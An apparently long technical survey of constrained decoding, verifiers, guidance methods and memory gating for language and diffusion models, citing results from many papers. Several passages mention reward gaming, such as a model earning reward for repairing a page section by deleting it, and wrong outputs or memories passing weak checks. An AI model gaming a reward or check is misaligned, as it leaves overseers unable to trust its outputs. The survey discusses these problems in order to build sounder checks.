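A verifier that knows the rule perfectly may not be enough either. In another example from Botta and colleagues, a valid string has an even number of 1s. The model writes all but the last digit at random, then chooses a last digit that makes the number of 1s odd, unless the earlier digits match one secret sequence, in which case it makes the number even. With 32 digits, finding that sequence takes about a billion attempts on average. Knowing only the rule doesn't help the verifier, because any unfinished string could still become valid with the right last digit. The verifier would also have to know which endings the model can write.

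Developers can train a process verifier when nobody can write an exact one. Botta and colleagues trained a small classifier on a language model's internal states to detect mistakes in unfinished texts, and let the sampler go back a few tokens up to four times per text. The classifier could not guarantee a valid text, but it reduced the average number of errors on 10,000 unfamiliar bracket sequences from 462 to 200. When CodeLlama, a language model for programming, wrote test cases for a Python function, the share of requested test cases that were correct and distinct rose from 66.0% to 71.4% (standard errors of 4.2 and 1.1 points, respectively).

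### Filling many positions at once

A diffusion language model usually fills several blank positions at each step and draws each token independently, so blocking tokens one position at a time can't guarantee valid output. Dang and Ermon give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so each position has to allow both characters, but independent draws can then produce "..". If both characters are equally likely in both positions, this happens a quarter of the time.

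Their method draws all the positions together, in two passes:

1. *Backward.* Starting from the end of the text, it computes the probability that the remaining tokens will lead from each automaton state to an accepting state.
2. *Forward.* It draws each token in proportion to the token's own probability times the figure computed for the state it leads to.

In the example, the weight is 0.5 × 1 for starting with "1" and 0.5 × 0.5 for starting with ".". The sampler therefore starts with "1" two-thirds of the time, and the three valid texts "11", "1." and ".1" are equally likely.

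The sampler keeps some of the drawn tokens, makes the other positions blank again, and repeats the process with new predictions. The kept tokens came from a valid text, so a valid completion always remains and the finished text is always valid. However, the sampler may not produce valid texts in the proportions they have under the base model, because each draw is exact only for the predictions at that step. A version that processes parts of the text in parallel added 4% to the running time, compared with 114% for the sequential version.

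Some constraints only fix the words at certain positions, such as the opening of a sentence. A common method resets those positions to the required words at every step. *Score Mismatch and Set-Constrained Sampling in Zero-Shot Conditional Discrete Diffusion* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this adds no bias if the model's noise consists of blanks. It can add bias if the noise consists of random words, because the network can't distinguish a required word from a random one. For positions that allow several words, the paper proposes choosing a combination of allowed words according to its probability under the base model, then filling in the rest.

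Enforcing a format can also reduce writing quality. Kim and colleagues tested DINGO, an earlier automaton-based method, on the diffusion language model LLaDA. Nearly all outputs matched the 110 patterns, but their average perplexity was 222.8, compared with 23.9 for unconstrained text, and a language model judge rated them incoherent.

Diffinity, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, guides the model without guaranteeing a match. It works with PLAID, a diffusion model that denoises lists of numbers representing words and converts them to text only at the end, so there are no tokens to block along the way. At each step, PLAID predicts how likely each word is at each position. Suppose the first character is "c" with probability 0.7, the second is "a" with probability 0.3 or "u" with probability 0.5, and the third is "t" with probability 0.5. The probability of "cat" or "cut" is then

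0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28.

Diffinity estimates the probability that the finished text will match a pattern, and adjusts the noisy state in the direction that raises the logarithm of this estimate fastest. It needs no training for a new pattern. But the estimate is only approximate, because it treats the positions in the text as independent.

Diffinity's outputs matched the 110 patterns 92.9% of the time and a set of JSON formats 68.4% of the time. Perplexity, measured only on matching outputs, was about the same as for unguided text (60.0 against 61.6). The judge's fluency rating fell from 46.0 to 35.8 out of 100.

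### Exact guidance and the effect of errors

The same idea applies to models that generate images or molecules. For a constraint, the function h that guides a denoising model becomes

h_t(x) = P(the finished output satisfies the constraint | X_t = x).

As with soft rewards, the sampler multiplies the base model's probability of moving from x to y by h(y)/h(x). Because h is zero in any state with no chance of a valid ending, the sampler never enters one, and every finished output is valid.

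In continuous time, the sampler adds ∇ log h = ∇h/h to the score, so for a given slope of h, the added term is larger where a valid ending is less likely. If the slope is 0.1, the term is 0.2 where h is 0.5 and 2 where h is 0.05. Guo and colleagues prove that exact guidance produces the base model's distribution restricted to valid outputs, provided the starting noise is also weighted by h. Practical samplers use unweighted noise, which makes only a small difference if the starting noise has almost no effect on whether the output is valid.

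Usually h has to be estimated from examples, and an accurate estimate of h can still have the wrong slope. For example, adding 0.01 · sin(1000x) to h changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10. Guo and colleagues therefore propose using runs of the base model to train one network to estimate h and another to estimate its slope.

They also bound the effect of the remaining error. If the push is wrong by at most η everywhere, the total variation distance between the guided outputs and the exact constrained distribution is at most

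½ · η · g · √T,

where T is the duration of the process and g is its highest noise level. The exact distribution contains no invalid outputs, so this is also a limit on the share of guided outputs that are invalid. With η = 0.1 and g = T = 1, up to 5% could be invalid. Keeping the error below η everywhere is difficult, because the correct push can grow without limit near the end of the process.

Rare constraints also magnify the base model's errors. If a share ρ of the real data satisfies the constraint, restricting both the model and the data to valid outputs can multiply the total variation distance between them by up to 3/(2ρ). With ρ = 1%, a distance of 0.001 could become 0.15. Rejection sampling has the same problem because it also returns only outputs that the base model produces.

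### Learning from yes-or-no labels

*Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (Jaiswal and Farooque, 2026) estimates h without running the base model during training. The method needs only finished examples and a verifier, a program that labels each example valid (1) or invalid (0). It adds a random amount of noise to each example and trains a small network to predict the example's label from the noisy version.

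Training minimises the squared error, so the best prediction for a noisy state is the average label of the examples that could have produced it. If 30% of those examples are valid, the best prediction is 0.3, which is h. The verifier labels the training data and is never called during sampling, so it can be slow and doesn't have to be differentiable. The base model's weights don't change. The sampler adds γ · ∇ log h to the score. The formula is exact when γ = 1, but Jaiswal and Farooque use larger values.

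One experiment used QM9, a dataset of small molecules. The filter required a molecular weight below 125, at most one hydrogen-bond donor and at most two acceptors.

| Guidance strength γ | Molecules that pass the filter | Unique molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 54.3% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 88.7% | 92.4% |
| 10 | 96.8% | 83.2% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 63.2% |

Stronger guidance produced more valid molecules but also more duplicates. A competing method draws five candidates at every step and favours the more promising ones. With this method, 96.0% of molecules were valid and 97.8% were unique, but its sample was smaller, which makes duplicates less likely. It also took 7.4 times as long as the base model's usual sampler.

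The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was tested with the constraint that its pictures be in shades of grey. The labels came from 30,000 photographs, of which 6.1% passed. Guidance raised the share of generated images that passed from 7.2% to 60.0%. Selecting among candidates at each step reached only 9.0% and took 16 times as much computation as guidance.

Jaiswal and Farooque also compared guidance with rejection sampling on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The last column shows how many times longer rejection sampling took per valid image.

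| Constraint | Valid without guidance | Valid with guidance | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many red pixels | 30.8% | 97.2% | 3.0 |
| Bright upper half | 22.5% | 99.5% | 4.2 |
| Very many red pixels | 1.7% | 95.5–99.0% | 53–55 |

The advantage grows as valid outputs become rarer, because rejection sampling needs more attempts while a guided run takes only about 6% longer than an unguided one. The ratios don't include the time to label examples and train the network.

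Whether this method works may depend on the kind of constraint. Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on PLAID's noisy states to recognise texts that would match a required pattern. The best classifier scored a matching text above a non-matching one 81% of the time. Guidance from it raised the texts' classifier scores, but only 2.3% of the outputs for natural-language patterns matched, and none of the outputs for JSON formats did.

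### The size of the push

Some guidance methods normalise the push, meaning they rescale it to a fixed size. This discards useful information about how strong the push should be. The correct push is weak in the early, noisy steps, when the state is a poor guide to whether the output will be valid. At any given step, it also tends to be stronger for samples that are less likely to end up valid.

Jaiswal and Farooque tested the second effect separately. They kept the direction of each push and the average size at each step, but gave every sample a push of the same size. The share of valid images fell from 99.0% to 80.6% for red pixels and from 99.7% to 82.5% for bright upper halves. With two other classifiers, it also fell by between 17 and 18.5 percentage points. Making the push proportional to 1/h recovered part of the loss, raising the share to 89.0% for red pixels and 94.3% for bright upper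 halves. Equal pushes also lowered the share of valid outputs in all 26 further tests, by 1.1 to 22.4 points.

Full normalisation also makes the early pushes too strong. At γ = 5, every image satisfied the constraint, but the images collapsed into a few types. On Stable Diffusion, a normalised classifier reached 65.1% at its best setting, compared with 60.0% for the learned h-function, but fell to 24.7% with stronger guidance. Jaiswal and Farooque do not claim that their result about equal pushes extends to Stable Diffusion.

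Even the best settings leave some failures. At γ = 10, about one molecule in 31 still fails the filter, and two in five Stable Diffusion images are not grey. Each finished output therefore still needs a final check, but guidance reduces the number of Stable Diffusion images generated for each one that passes from 14 to about 1.7. Discarding the failures does not undo other effects of strong guidance, such as the duplicate molecules.

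### What a formal constraint can express

A guarantee of validity covers only the requirements written into the rule. Dang and Ermon tested their automaton method on tasks with known answers. The table gives results for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, when it chose the most probable tokens. With the constraint, every output was valid.

| Task | What the automaton requires | Valid without constraint | Correct without constraint | Correct with constraint |
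|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target number | Correct arithmetic that ends at the target | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | Grid format, with the given digits unchanged | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Function calls in JSON | A call that fits the function's definition | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Database queries | SQL grammar, with existing tables and columns | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Mathematics word problems | Symbols only inside marked expressions | 80.2% | 39.9% | 40.2% |

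In the number task, the automaton's rule fully defines a correct answer, so every valid output is correct. The Sudoku automaton leaves out the rules for rows, columns and boxes because including them would make it exponentially larger. About 8% of the valid grids are wrong. Almost half of the valid database queries return the wrong result. The constraint raised the share of valid queries from 72% to 100% but hardly changed the share of correct ones.

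A finite automaton also can't check brackets nested to unlimited depth, because it has a fixed number of states. A length limit makes the check possible, but the automaton may become very large. More general programs can check more, for example by running code against tests, but with them it is usually harder to tell whether an unfinished output can still pass.

No check on the text alone can establish that a statement is true. An automaton can require a date in the right format, but it can't verify that the event happened on that date. A program could compare the date with a database, but that would guarantee only that the two match, and the database may be wrong. A valid output can also be harmful, and Dang and Ermon warn that their method could help someone produce well-formed but malicious function calls or database queries.

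## Who accepts the finished output, the reward or a separate check?

A system can release the output with the highest reward or use a separate check to decide what to accept. With a separate check, a faulty reward wastes effort but can't by itself get a bad output accepted. The check's own errors still limit the quality of accepted outputs, however many candidates the system generates. Relying on the reward alone takes fewer resources, and some tasks have no formal test to use instead.

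### The order of choosing and checking

In the four-output example, the reward model gives the unacceptable output D the highest score. Suppose the system draws four outputs and checks only the one with the highest score. In 18.5% of batches that output is D, so the check rejects it and the system has nothing to return, even though nearly all of those batches also contain an acceptable output. If the system instead checks all four and picks the highest-scoring one that passes, it has nothing to return only when all four are D, which happens about 6 times in a million.

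The system can get the same result with less work than checking all four outputs if it ranks them by score and checks from the top down until one passes. In the example, this takes an average of 1.2 checks per batch. The extra 0.2 comes from the reward model's error about D, which the check always rejects.

### When a check is worth its cost

Dughmi and colleagues work out how to divide effort between drawing candidates and checking them. Drawing and scoring a candidate takes a fixed amount of effort, and checking it takes another fixed amount, usually larger. The system may stop only when a candidate passes. A candidate with score r passes the check with probability h(r).

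Suppose first that the system knows h and how often each score occurs. Let J be the average cost of finding an acceptable output from a fresh start, under the best policy. Checking a candidate saves that cost with probability h(r), so the check is worthwhile when h(r) · J exceeds the cost of a check. The best policy therefore checks every candidate whose h(r) is above a threshold τ and discards the rest, where τ is the cost of a check divided by J. The threshold solves

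(cost of a check) · E[max(h(r) − τ, 0)] = τ · (cost of a candidate).

For example, suppose drawing a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. One candidate in ten gets a high score and passes half the time, while the others pass 1% of the time. The equation gives a threshold of τ = 25% and an average of J = 40 units per accepted candidate, so the system should check only the high scorers. Checking every candidate would take 186 units on average. If drawing a candidate took 100 units instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 0.5%, and checking every candidate would be best.

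In practice nobody knows h. The algorithm that Dughmi and colleagues propose, ADAP, uses only the order of the scores. It assumes that candidates with higher scores pass at least as often as candidates with lower ones, and it works in rounds:

1. Set a cost range for the round, twice as high as in the round before.
2. Consider every plan within that range that draws 1, 2, 4, 8 or more candidates (always a power of two) and checks the same number or a smaller power of two. Note the largest number of candidates and the largest number of checks in any of these plans.
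3. Draw twice that many new candidates, score them, and add them to a pool of unchecked candidates.
4. Check candidates from the pool in order of score, up to six times the number of checks from step 2, and remove each one from the pool.
5. Stop at the first candidate that passes. If none does, begin the next round.

If drawing a candidate takes 1 unit of effort and checking one takes 10, the first round draws 8 candidates and allows 6 checks, the second draws 32 and allows 12, and the third draws 64 and allows 24. Both numbers then double each round. Easy prompts usually finish in the first round or two, and hard ones get more effort without anyone having to predict their difficulty.

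Dughmi and colleagues prove that ADAP's average cost is at most 154 times that of the best policy that knows h. This factor is too large to help set a budget, but it is the same for easy and hard prompts. They also prove that some assumption about the scores is necessary. If scores could relate to passing in any way, then for every policy there would be cases where its cost is at least r/4 times the optimum, where r is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a candidate.

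The researchers tested ADAP on HMMT math contest problems, where the check compared final answers, and on LiveCodeBench programming problems, where it ran hidden tests. Each problem had 512 candidates, which they put in ten random orders. The fixed policy in the table draws the same number of candidates and makes the same number of checks on every problem.

| | HMMT | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
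| Problems with a correct candidate | 27 | 83 |
| Average cost of ADAP | 1,819 | 748 |
| Cheapest fixed policy that always succeeds | 5,330 | 4,102 |
| Ratio of the two costs | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Success of the best fixed policy at ADAP's cost | 74.4% | 88.0% |

The ratios fall to 2.5 and 5.1 if the fixed policy can use different numbers, chosen in hindsight, for each random order. A policy that sorted problems into ten groups by their true difficulty would use about half the resources ADAP does on HMMT and two-thirds on LiveCodeBench, but a real system would not know that difficulty.

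The reward model was much better at ranking programs than mathematical solutions. On average, it scored a correct program above an incorrect one 87% of the time, but a correct mathematical solution above an incorrect one only 60% of the time. On about 30% of the mathematics problems, it did no better than chance, and the assumption about scores probably fails on some of those problems. ADAP still found a correct solution every time, using an average of 155 checks per mathematics problem and 61 per programming problem.

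The results leave out every problem for which none of the 512 candidates was correct, including 33 of the 60 from HMMT. ADAP would never stop on a problem the generator can't solve, so a real system also needs a compute limit.

### When wrong outputs pass

Dughmi and colleagues define a correct output as one that passes the check. Real checks sometimes pass wrong outputs, and even a small error rate matters when correct outputs are rare. Suppose 2% of candidates are correct, and the check passes all of them along with 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 correct ones and 98 wrong ones pass, so about a third of the accepted outputs are wrong. To reduce that share to 1%, the check would have to pass only about one in 5,000 wrong candidates.

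Drawing more candidates doesn't help with this. Let a be the chance that a candidate is right and passes, and b the chance that it is wrong and passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if the system draws N candidates and picks at random among those that pass, it returns a right output with probability

a/(a + b) · (1 − (1 − a − b)^N).

In the example, the system returns a right output 18% of the time with 10 candidates and 64% with 100, but never more than 67%. The rate of wrong outputs also rises, from 9% with 10 candidates to 31% with 100.

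Steering can improve these figures by making right outputs more common. If it raised their share of candidates from 2% to 20%, only 4% of accepted outputs would be wrong. But if it also made wrong outputs more plausible, so that 10% of them passed the check instead of 1%, that figure would be 29%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write programs until one passed the standard tests of the HumanEval benchmark, then judged the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of its passing programs were wrong. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into integers, and it passed because the standard tests contained only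 integers.

Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm from wrong programs. When they set that harm at four times the benefit of a right program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if the attempts were free. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. If a model gets a task right once in 1,000 attempts and 1% of its wrong programs pass, 91% of its passing programs are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same problem in training data, where drawing more samples on hard mathematics problems makes it more likely that a wrong solution passes and becomes a "preferred" example for DPO.

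Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs pass HumanEval's tests more often, with pass rates rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured a different rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong, so both findings can be true. If a model is right 5% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 22% of its passing programs are wrong. That share is only 3% for a model that is right 90% of the time, even if 31% of its wrong programs pass. Developers therefore have to measure the check's error rate again after changing, steering or training the generator.

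### Repeating the check

A check that wrongly accepts an answer once tends to accept it again, so running it several times removes fewer mistakes than it would if the mistakes were random. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, and a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Extra verdicts lower the best achievable accuracy on a problem whenever they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers, which happened on 61% of the problems.

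On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes were less consistent. Using nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of correct final answers by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

Adding more tests can fail for the same reason. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a model writes the tests for programming tasks that contain a false premise. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely changed how often the system picked a wrong program when a right one was available on one benchmark, and helped only slightly on another. The paper attributes this to contaminated tests rather than too few tests.

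A check can also reject good outputs, which matters most when there are few candidates. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, a language model judged whether each repair was correct. With only one candidate per problem, discarding the repairs it rejected lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Bounding the error rate

Conformal methods use known examples to set a pass mark with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose developers collect 199 wrong outputs and set the pass mark at the second-highest of their scores. If a new wrong output comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It beats the pass mark only if it takes one of the top two, so, ignoring ties, it has a 1% chance of passing. This holds for any scoring rule, but a poor one will also reject most good outputs.

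The guarantee applies only while new outputs resemble the examples, so stronger steering can break it. It also limits only the share of wrong outputs that pass, so many accepted outputs can still be wrong when right candidates are rare. For example, if 2% of candidates are right and the check accepts all of them plus 1% of the wrong ones, about a third of accepted outputs are wrong.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, avoid the first restriction by adjusting the pass mark continuously. Their system has an easily computed score between 0 and 1, such as a reward, and a more demanding check, such as review by a human expert. For each output, it can accept or reject on the score alone, or run the more demanding check.

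If the score equals the true probability that the output is right, the best rule has two thresholds. Suppose running the separate check counts as a loss of 1, accepting a wrong output as a loss of 20, and rejecting a right one as a loss of 10. Without the check, accepting an output with score w has an expected loss of 20(1 − w), and rejecting it has an expected loss of 10w. The system should therefore accept above 0.95, reject below 0.1, and run the check in between. It skips the check only for scores outside that range, so it saves many checks when most scores are near 0 or 1.

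The algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, doesn't rely on the score being a true probability. It occasionally sends an output to the resource-intensive check even when the score is high enough to accept it, and uses the results to adjust the thresholds. If a wrong output scored above the acceptance threshold, the algorithm raises the threshold, and if it scored below, the algorithm lowers the threshold by a much smaller amount. It makes larger adjustments for outputs it rarely checks, to compensate for the ones it didn't check. With a target of 1%, the threshold settles where about 1% of wrong outputs score above it.

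Kiyani and colleagues prove that the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections stay near their targets for any sequence of requests, however bad the score is. Over short runs, the rates can exceed the targets by a margin. The guarantee counts errors against the stronger check's verdicts, so it doesn't cover that check's own mistakes. It limits the same rate as the conformal pass mark does.

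### Letting the reward accept

A reward model can score an essay or an unfinished proof in a fraction of a second, and no program can check whether an essay is correct. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a reward model to decide what to accept, in order to save computation. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model accepts or replaces them, under a rule that gives the final text the same distribution as the large model's own output. This rule can reject good drafts just because their wording differs from what the large model would have produced.

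The reward-guided version, RSD, works one reasoning step at a time. The small model drafts a step, and a process reward model scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is at least 0.7, RSD keeps it. Otherwise the large model writes a replacement, which RSD keeps without scoring.

With a 7-billion-parameter model drafting for a 72-billion-parameter one, RSD solved 88.0% of the problems in MATH500. The large model alone solved 85.6% and needed nearly 4.4 times as much computation. Over six benchmarks, RSD averaged 72.7%, against 71.8% for the large model. In a smaller pairing, the draft model answered 48% of the MATH500 questions without help from the larger model. Later work keeps the idea but changes the rule for accepting steps. *Arbitrage* (2025) argues that a fixed threshold calls the large model even when that model is unlikely to write a better step, and *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) replaces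 the separate reward model with signals from inside the language model.

These results show that choosing steps by reward can work well in mathematics, where researchers could grade the final answers against known solutions. About one finished answer in eight was still wrong, and RSD has no further check to catch such errors. RSD did worse on open-ended writing, where the case for reward-based acceptance is strongest. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, an 8-billion-parameter model alone had a win rate of 24.5% against a fixed competitor, while RSD with a 1-billion-parameter draft model had 18.9%. The researchers had to use a reward model meant for complete answers here, and they barely tuned the threshold, so a better reward might narrow the gap.

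Iyengar's results also vary by subject. On MATH-500, returning the candidate with the highest combined score from many reward models and judges gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when using the judges' yes-or-no verdicts. On GPQA, using the combined score gave a correct answer only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single verdict. A developer would need some answers of known quality to find out which method suits a new task.

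### A gate inside the training reward

Some developers put the check into the training reward instead. Choubey, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to design web pages with the reward

R = G · max(0, weighted sum of quality scores − penalties).

The gate G is 1 if the page builds, displays without errors and passes several other tests, and 0 otherwise. A page that fails any of these tests receives no reward, however good it looks.

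This kind of gate acts only during training, so a separate check still has to reject finished pages that don't build. The model also learns whatever earns the reward, including ways around the gate. One of the gate's tests gives zero reward to a repair that makes another part of the page worse. Without that test, the model could earn the reward for fixing a faulty section by deleting it.

In the earlier example, 33% of the outputs that passed the check were wrong. If training rewarded only passing that check, and continued until every output passed with the same share wrong, running the check again before release would reject nothing. A second check that was not used in training, and that also passes 1% of wrong outputs, would reduce the wrong share to about 0.5% if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first.

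Choubey and colleagues keep one such judgement out of the reward R. A panel of three to five senior designers compares pages without knowing which model made them. The researchers suspend a type of training task when the reward from automatic judges rises but the score from the designers, or from a judge model kept out of training, stays flat or falls. The designers preferred the trained model's pages to the base model's in 60% of comparisons.

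The panel's choices also determine which automatic scores may enter the reward, so the panel is not fully independent of training. A score qualifies only if it agrees with the designers on at least 85% of test pairs and passes three other tests, including one with pages built to exploit it. Only 7 of the 16 scores measured on the displayed page qualified. The model never trains directly on the designers' verdicts, but its reward uses scores selected to match their taste, so a shared weakness in their judgment could still affect the pages.

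## What may be stored for later use, and who decides?

When a system stores a wrong output, later runs read it and can repeat the mistake, so the error can spread beyond the original task. Using the same reward to steer generation and approve storage makes this worse, because outputs the reward overrates become more common and then enter the store. A separate check on what enters the store can stop this, but the reward still has influence if it decides which stored items the system retrieves. The checks can also fail, and in one audit they let through most of the unsupported entries.

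### How one wrong entry spreads

Many AI agents keep a memory of earlier tasks and add relevant entries to the prompt for a new one. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) describes a web agent that learns to edit the first row of a table after filtering it. This works only when the right row comes first. Suppose the agent stores the rule after a lucky success and then edits the wrong row in a table with a different order. The website still displays a message confirming that the change was saved. If the reward model relies on that message, it gives the run a high score, and the system stores the run as another success. Memory now holds two entries with the same faulty rule, so the next agent is more likely to retrieve one.

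Wrong entries can come to outnumber correct ones if the reward approves them more often. Suppose 1% of the entries in a large memory are wrong. In each round, agents follow every entry once, and each approved run adds another entry like the one it followed. If the reward approves 90% of the runs based on wrong entries and 60% of those based on correct entries, the number of wrong entries grows by a factor of 1.9 per round and the number of correct entries by 1.6. Wrong entries make up 5% of the memory after 10 rounds, 24% after 20 and 64% after 30.

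Now suppose a separate check decides what to store, and it approves only 10% of the runs based on wrong entries. The share of wrong entries falls to about 0.02% after 10 rounds, even though the check still makes mistakes and nobody deletes anything. The outcome depends on whether the approver accepts wrong entries more or less often than right ones.

The same loop can occur in a skill library, which stores reusable procedures such as programs or written instructions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, treats each update to such a library as a form of learning, because it changes what future agents read and therefore how they act. Training data have a more lasting effect. Once a model has been trained on a bad preference pair, deleting the pair does not undo that training, whereas agents stop reading a bad memory once it is deleted.

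### Requiring every check to pass

Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *EPOCH*, describe a system that searches for better programs and mathematical constructions. A score guides the search, but a candidate also has to pass a set of checks, called gates, before the system keeps it as a result:

1. *Contract.* Before the search, a task contract fixes what the system may change, which gates apply, how much computation it may use and how strong a claim the result may support.
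2. *Proposal.* A language model proposes a candidate, explains why it should work and names a finding that would refute it.
3. *Gates.* The gates cover format, permitted changes, resource use, correctness, an attempt to refute the candidate, and whether the result can be reproduced. Each gate returns pass, fail or unresolved.
4. *Record.* The system adds the candidate and its results to a permanent history, whether or not it passed.
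5. *Replacement.* The candidate replaces the current best result only if it passes every required gate and has a better score.
6. *Replay.* When the search ends, the system runs the chosen result again in a clean process. This final test cannot influence the choice.

EPOCH therefore writes failed candidates without admitting them. Later proposals can learn from a failure, but the failed candidate can't become the result.

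EPOCH leaves the decision open in "unresolved" cases, such as when a test cannot start because a device is missing. Counting such a case as a failure would steer the search away from an idea that may be good, and counting it as a pass would admit an unchecked candidate.

EPOCH accepts a program only if it passes every required gate. The gates measure different things, so a pass on one cannot make up for a failure on another. Suppose a program for combining two images runs faster than the current one but gives wrong values at the edges. If it passes five gates and fails only correctness, EPOCH rejects it, even though its average of 83% would clear a pass mark of 80%.

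This rule ensures that the current result has always passed every gate, as long as the starting result and each replacement have. The gates can still miss errors, as HumanEval's standard tests did.

Guo and colleagues tested how much each part contributed on six tasks that involved tuning machine-learning models. Removing the admission step lowered the average score from 77.5 to 40.2, and the full system did better on all six tasks. But in each task the best of five versions of the system gets 100 and the worst gets 0, so even a small difference in performance can look large. Removing the memory of earlier trials lowered the average by only 13 points, and the version without it did better than the full system on two tasks. All these results come from EPOCH's own developers.

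### Separating the agent from the verifier

A system can also separate roles by controlling who may confirm that a task succeeded. *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service from Zep AI that turns records of agents' work into written skills. An agent can report its own success, but the service marks that report as self-reported. Stronger confirmation must come from a registered tool or outside system, or from an authorized person. The service sets the strength of each confirmation based on who submitted it and ignores any strength the submitter claims.

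One language model then drafts a skill from the verified records, and another checks the draft against the evidence. Agents cannot retrieve the draft until the service admits it. A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one piece of evidence, so an agent cannot build support for a skill by repeating the same task.

These rules keep an agent from approving its own work, but the verifier can still be wrong. The service confirms where a verdict came from but does not check whether it is true, and it does not run a skill before admitting it. Verified outcomes also change a skill's search rank, so a faulty verifier could help a bad skill be admitted and then move it up the search results.

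In the company's own tests, a strong model attempted tasks from three benchmarks and the service wrote skills from its verified records. The skills then raised three weaker models' pass rates on the same tasks by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. Most of the gain was on tasks the strong model had solved, so these tests show that the skills help with repeated tasks, not new ones.

### Influence without permission to write

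The memory system in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* checks identity and permissions before a fact enters its main store. Its developers found that they had no comparable control over how rewards changed retrieval. A reward could reweight the search methods, and so change which memories entered a prompt, without writing any facts to the store.

How a reward ranks stored facts matters even when every fact is true. Suppose a memory contains one report that a drug lowers blood pressure and another that it causes dizziness. If the reward ranks the second report so low that the agent never reads it, the agent may recommend the drug without warning about dizziness.

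The developers found that the system had not learned from rewards to favor any search setting. For each setting, the system keeps two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1 in the simplest case. A reward r between 0 and 1 adds r to α and 1 − r to β, and the setting's estimated value is α/(α + β). Across three stores, all 459 settings still had an estimated value of exactly 0.5 after 5,657 uses.

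The developers found several faults but could not determine how much each had contributed. Two parts of the program differed in which session identifiers they treated as real conversations, so evidence that a memory had been useful never reached the reward calculation. The system also recorded missing evidence as a reward of 0.5, which leaves the estimate unchanged but increases its certainty, so later rewards move it less. A first reward of 1 moves the estimate by 0.167, but after 200 rewards of 0.5, the same reward moves it by only 0.0025.

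The false 0.5 also entered the training data. All 492 outcome scores recorded in the developers' own store had this value, and later training would treat each one as a moderate success, when it should have meant "no evidence".

The developers then tested a repair in simulated use, with 120 memory searches in each condition. No estimate changed with the identifier fault present, but all 82 settings in use changed without it, by up to 0.343. Nothing changed when the simulated agent did not act on the memories it retrieved. The test shows that a reward can alter retrieval settings without having permission to write facts. The developers did not measure the effect on real answers. All 165 settings in their live store still had an estimated value of 0.5 after the repair. Outsiders can run the same diagnostic checks on other stores but cannot reproduce these figures, because the developers' stores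 are private.

### Letting a score decide what to store

MemGuard, the memory system from Wang and colleagues, uses the same score to admit memories and to rank them later. After each task, a language model rates the run from 1 to 5 on task completion, consistency with the evidence, validity of the steps, and how well the lesson would generalise. MemGuard converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them to get a reward. A memory becomes active only if its reward is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence score is at least 0.60. Otherwise MemGuard rejects it, keeps it as provisional, or stores it as a warning about what to avoid. Ordinary retrieval ignores provisional memories.

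Averaging lets high ratings make up for a low one, which EPOCH rules out. Ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1 give a reward of 0.75, which clears the reward threshold even if the 1 is for consistency with the evidence. Ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 3 give 0.69 and miss it. The first memory might still fail the confidence threshold, and disagreement between the ratings can trigger a second look.

Wang and colleagues keep the score attached to each memory because a harmful memory can look as relevant as a useful one. The score later affects search rank, the choice between conflicting memories and the decision to archive old ones. They tested MemGuard on four benchmarks with four language models, averaging five runs of each combination, and it had the highest success rate in all 16. The table gives success rates in percent on WebArena, a set of web tasks. ReasoningBank is an earlier memory system, and the one-time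 filter uses the verifier to admit memories but not to manage them afterwards.

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | One-time filter | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 32.8 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 44.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 44.2 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 39.4 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 56.4 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 69.1 |

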